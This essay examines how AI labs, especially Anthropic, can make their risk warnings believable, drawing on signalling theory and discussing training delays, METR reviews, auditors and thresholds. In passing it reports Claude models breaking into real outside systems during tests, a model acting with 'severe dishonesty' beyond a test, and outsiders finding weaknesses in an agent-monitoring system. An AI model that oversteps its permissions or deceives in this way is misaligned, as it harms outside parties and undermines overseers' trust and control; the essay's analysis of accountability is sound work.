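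The researcher would then ask officials how likely a catastrophe is, where AI ranks among ten other problems, and whether they would like a briefing, which those who say yes would receive. These questions would measure belief, priority and a small action separately. To detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, the researcher would need about 250 officials in each. Testing whether the reminder affected Republicans and Democrats differently would take about 2,000 officials for that comparison alone, which is almost four times the size of Congress but less than a third of the number of state legislators.

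## How a company that sells AI can make its warnings believable

Economic theory offers a guide to when a listener should believe a lab. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes cheap talk, in which an informed speaker makes claims that a listener can't check before acting on them. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer the speaker's claims have to be for the listener to believe them. In the paper's standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener's guess to be too high. If the speaker wants it 0.1 too high, the speaker can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the speaker wants it 0.25 or more too high, the listener should ignore everything the speaker says. A lab that gains when people overestimate its models is in a similar position, so a listener might accept that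 the lab sees some danger but disregard the exact percentage it gives.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes how a signal can be believable. Employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from a degree if able people find degrees easier to earn, even if the course taught nothing useful. By the same reasoning, a lab wouldn't make its warnings more believable by burning a billion dollars in public, because that would show only that it had the money.

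Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has good grounds for its warning. If labs with and without good grounds are both 80% likely to give the warning, hearing it shouldn't change that estimate. Now suppose the warning comes with a sacrifice that 80% of labs with good grounds would make, but only 20% of the others would. Of every 100 labs, 30 have good grounds and 24 of those make the sacrifice, as do 14 of the other 70. Seeing a lab make the sacrifice should therefore raise the estimate to 24 in 38, or 63%. If the lab could have made it and didn't, the estimate should fall to 6 in 62, or about 10%.

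To judge whether a measure makes a lab's warning more believable, a listener has to ask what a lab without good grounds for its warning would lose by taking the same measure, whether outsiders can check that the lab took it, and what else might explain it.

### Six weeks without a training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay in Anthropic's training, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, and presented the company's own measures as first steps towards following them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more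 than a few months apart.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives its median figures:

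| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

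Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimate is small because research continues during the delay, and the lab can presumably use the time to plan a better training run. The group called even the 14-day wait "non-negligible", although it wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and might be expected to belittle anything less.

If the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days, a lab that didn't believe its own warnings could accept it too. The lost sales might be a larger setback, perhaps $800 million on the earlier assumption about the next model, but Anthropic had raised more than $90 billion eleven days before. Suppose half of the labs without good grounds would also have delayed. The listener in the example should then move from 30% to 41%, well short of 63%.

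Outsiders also can't see when a training run starts. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that somebody inside would expose it. Several Anthropic employees have criticised the company in public, which supports his point. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit.

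The 14-day wait may prove to be the better signal. Anthropic has to accept the delay again with every frontier model, and an outsider with access to its systems could check which models its researchers were using. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and could end it at any time.

Anyone can check whether Anthropic has paused its releases, but its motive for pausing is harder to judge. Anthropic spent heavily on short-term computing power in the third quarter, and a company short of capacity may lose little by holding back a model that costs more to run.

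### Whether slowing down saves money

Wimbish and Dayen suspect that money explains the labs' enthusiasm for a slowdown. They point out that over the same weekend in September, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety" and Amodei published his first essay on slowing down. They also cite signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards organisation, which they see as the beginnings of a cartel.

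Their explanation fits OpenAI fairly well. That month, investors were refusing to pay the price OpenAI wanted, and its revenue had stopped growing. A company in that position would probably have postponed its listing even if it thought its models perfectly safe.

Saving money doesn't explain Anthropic's November delay well. Anthropic had plenty of cash, and its largest contracts require it to pay for computing power even if it goes unused, so moving a training run to January saves little. Anthropic could use the spare capacity to serve customers, but that would be a reason to delay every model.

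The financial explanation is most plausible for proposals that all the labs slow down together, because an agreement would let each lab order fewer chips for future models without falling behind its rivals. A lab worried about its bills would want an agreement as much as a lab worried about extinction, so a lab's support for one is little evidence of which worry it has. An agreement could still be a good idea even if labs support it for financial reasons.

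A lab's requests to legislators are easier to check than its motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that a draft AI bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. In his November essay, Amodei instead argues that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points.

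Keeping liability exposes Anthropic to costs from the products it sells today, so support for it is a better signal than support for rules about future models. Timnit Gebru suspects that the labs' warnings are a bid for favourable rules. Her suspicion would be somewhat weaker if Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same thing as its chief executive, and somewhat stronger if they return to something like the October draft.

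### Warnings beside product launches

In the first half of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in the same two weeks both companies released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidentially for an IPO.

This doesn't show that the warnings were false. A company might release a model it fears because it believes its rivals will release strong models anyway. But when a lab releases a warning and a product together, listeners can't tell whether it is frightened or advertising, since it would act the same way in either case.

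In August all the frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", after a series of incidents in which their models broke into other people's systems. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a success story but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

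Roon had pointed out that these pauses are weak signals, because a lab whose test environment lets models escape has to repair it, whatever it thinks about extinction. Anthropic's November delay avoids this weakness, since Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted it.

OpenAI representatives have also told reporters, according to ABC News, that they discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and that the labs need independent auditors if the government won't regulate them. Such talks require no sacrifice from the labs, and the public can't observe them. OpenAI did something more informative that autumn when it let two outsiders spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, and METR, where one of them works, published an account in October. Anthropic had allowed a similar exercise in the spring.

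### Publishing your own failures

A report that embarrasses the company publishing it is hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had found three of them by July, after an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company came across the fourth case, a break-in from January, while gathering records to give to METR.

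Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case is the most informative, because Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it. Other incidents were likely to come out anyway. OpenAI could hardly hide a break-in that Hugging Face had suffered, and a company about to sell shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose what it knows. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote about its test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published its own investigation at the same time,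 so readers could compare the two accounts.

Anthropic's half-yearly risk reports contain more admissions. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people using Claude for chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists others, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

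None of this flatters a company that sells itself as the careful one. The stories of AI break-ins do still make the models look powerful, but the faulty filter hardly does. A more serious objection is that a company can admit to small failures to seem candid about large ones, and only someone who can read the records can rule that out.

### What METR found

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews labs' safety claims. Three of its 2026 reviews examined Anthropic's half-yearly risk reports. METR (2026) published the first in May. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the second, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The third, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November.

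| Published in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May | The February risk report and some non-public material | The risk from AI automating research was very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't show it |
| 20 October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the August report | The risk from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough |
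| 5 November | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | The risk from automated research was low, but the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

All three agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised its case. In May METR criticised a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model, partly because the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had been able to rely only on the report.

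Jurkovic and colleagues called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, the next generation may not be safe.

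Inviting a reviewer who can publish is close to what Spence had in mind, because a lab with a good case loses little by it and a lab with a bad case risks having that fact published. But the strength of the signal depends on the terms of the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers said so. Still, when a lab has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows. If the lab would block a damning review, a mildly critical one is less informative than it seems.

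Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would get company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

A company can still remove confidential information from an outside review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a lab speeds up its research, but a lab with something to hide would give the same one. METR kept the right to report its overall conclusions and to tell readers when those conclusions depended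 on evidence it couldn't show. For that evidence, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

### Reviewers the lab invited

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) disputes that METR deserves that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. It takes no cash from the labs for its work, but for its research it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.

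Some of METR's recent funding came through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for that programme. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not legally audit the company. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. SE Gyges therefore rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors governments place inside banks.

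The comparison with bank supervisors is too generous, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But the objection is weaker as a reason to ignore METR's findings. A reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that the company's evidence was inadequate, or told readers how much the company had removed. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months of 2026, though that makes it independent only if the donors have no stake in the labs. Such ties are more likely to affect what a reviewer investigates, or how much benefit of the doubt Anthropic gets when the evidence is unclear, and those effects are hard to see from outside.

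Who chooses and pays the reviewers also matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

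The coming audits of American labs may look more like the old Gujarat system. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This would carry out the voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will pick their auditors before those standards exist.

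Since all six have made the promise, hiring an auditor won't show which of them takes the danger seriously. The auditors' findings could, if the auditors can publish them and ask all six the same questions. Findings about SpaceX would be especially useful because METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the labs in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part but SpaceX did not. A company that wanted people to believe its auditor could pay the fee into a common fund and ask the government to choose the auditor.

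### Lines drawn in advance

A lab can also promise to add safeguards or halt a release if a model reaches a specified level of ability. The promise is risky for the lab because a model may reach that level in the middle of a funding round. A lab that didn't believe in the danger would avoid such a promise or make sure it could get out of it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August records that the company had updated two of them since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new chemical and biological weapons. In this report, METR thought the models might already have crossed the early warning for automated research.

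A company can have honest reasons to change a threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's models did so well on its best tests of research ability that the tests were no longer useful, and a threshold that depends on such a test has to change. But a reader can't easily tell an honest change from a convenient one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the current policy requires almost nothing of Anthropic before it releases a model except a good argument that the model is safe. "They decide what is a good argument," he writes. The 14-day wait has a similar problem, since somebody has to judge whether a model "advances the frontier".

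Two rules that are fairly easy to adopt would help. A lab that changes a threshold could report for one more period whether its models had crossed the old one. It could also let an outside reviewer, rather than the people who would lose the sale, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Amodei's proposed law would go further and let the government block releases, and even training, if the danger was too great.

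### Choosing the messenger

The same evidence may persuade more people when someone outside the company presents it. In Engagious's tests, a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in swayed conservatives who had been unmoved by the executives' warnings. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents that policymakers needed facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

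A lab can make its warnings more believable by giving outsiders its records and letting them use those records as they choose. It can't simply appoint an independent messenger, because a messenger it appointed wouldn't be independent. Anthropic gained more credibility by helping METR investigate its incidents than it would have by publishing another essay.

Staff who leave can also deliver warnings. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team a little earlier to join METR. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. People resign for many reasons, so a listener learns more from someone who moves to a non-profit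 than from someone who joins a rival lab. Benton's move also adds to the ties between METR and Anthropic that worry SE Gyges, although it gives METR someone who knows where to look for problems.

A lab's contracts affect how many former employees speak publicly about it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but his willingness to lose them was still good evidence of his sincerity. If labs let people who leave keep their shares and speak freely, each resignation will be weaker evidence of sincerity, but the public will hear from many more people. Adopting that policy would also be evidence that a lab has little to hide, because a lab with something to hide would have more to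 lose from it.

### Softer words

In June 2026, some observers expected the labs to stop frightening people. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article in the marketing outlet The State of AI, relays Cal Newport's report that some investors had privately asked founders to stop scaring the customers they needed. The article predicts that the labs' language would shift from "existential" to "enterprise-grade" before the share sales.

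This was only partly right. Anthropic's prospectus was milder than its staff, but in September Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to take over the internet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) did observe a change in vocabulary, with all the frontier labs settling on "pacing", a blander word than "pausing". Amodei's November essay is also calmer, saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small", whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown.

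If investors did ask for softer language, fear was hurting sales to businesses, which counts against the idea that fear is good advertising. But the evidence that they asked is thin, consisting of secondhand accounts of private remarks. The softer language could also come from legal advice or a sincere belief that the danger has become more manageable.

The public might not miss the warnings if AI labs issued fewer of them. *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*, a column in Fast Company Middle East, cites an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 57% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. It also notes that Altman dismissed Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos as "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. The column argues that the labs should talk less about doom without suppressing the dangers.

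If the labs said nothing, nobody could suspect them of advertising, and the subject would be left to people with less to gain. But silence would be less honest in one respect, because the labs know things about their models that nobody else can find out. If Anthropic had said nothing, the public would never have learned about the January break-in. And when a lab that has warned people for years goes quiet, they can't tell whether the danger has passed or the lab's lawyers have told it to stop.

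A company would do better to keep its warnings but separate them from its marketing. The technical report OpenAI released with GPT-4 in 2023 described both the model's new abilities and how people might misuse it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 combined a warning, a claim about the model's abilities and an offer of free use to selected organisations. Much of the suspicion would disappear if the staff who write about danger published on fixed dates, whether or not the company had something to launch, and left out comparisons with competitors' products.

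Anthropic's risk reports already come close to giving readers warnings they can check. The August report covers February to July and rates several kinds of risk on the same scale as the previous one, so a reader can see that the rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low". The "low" rating applies to models that Anthropic had already built, while Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI will go catastrophically wrong for human civilisation covers AI that nobody has built yet, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If Anthropic printed the rating and the estimate in the same report, and said what would have to happen for "low" to become "moderate", readers could check the next report against the last one.
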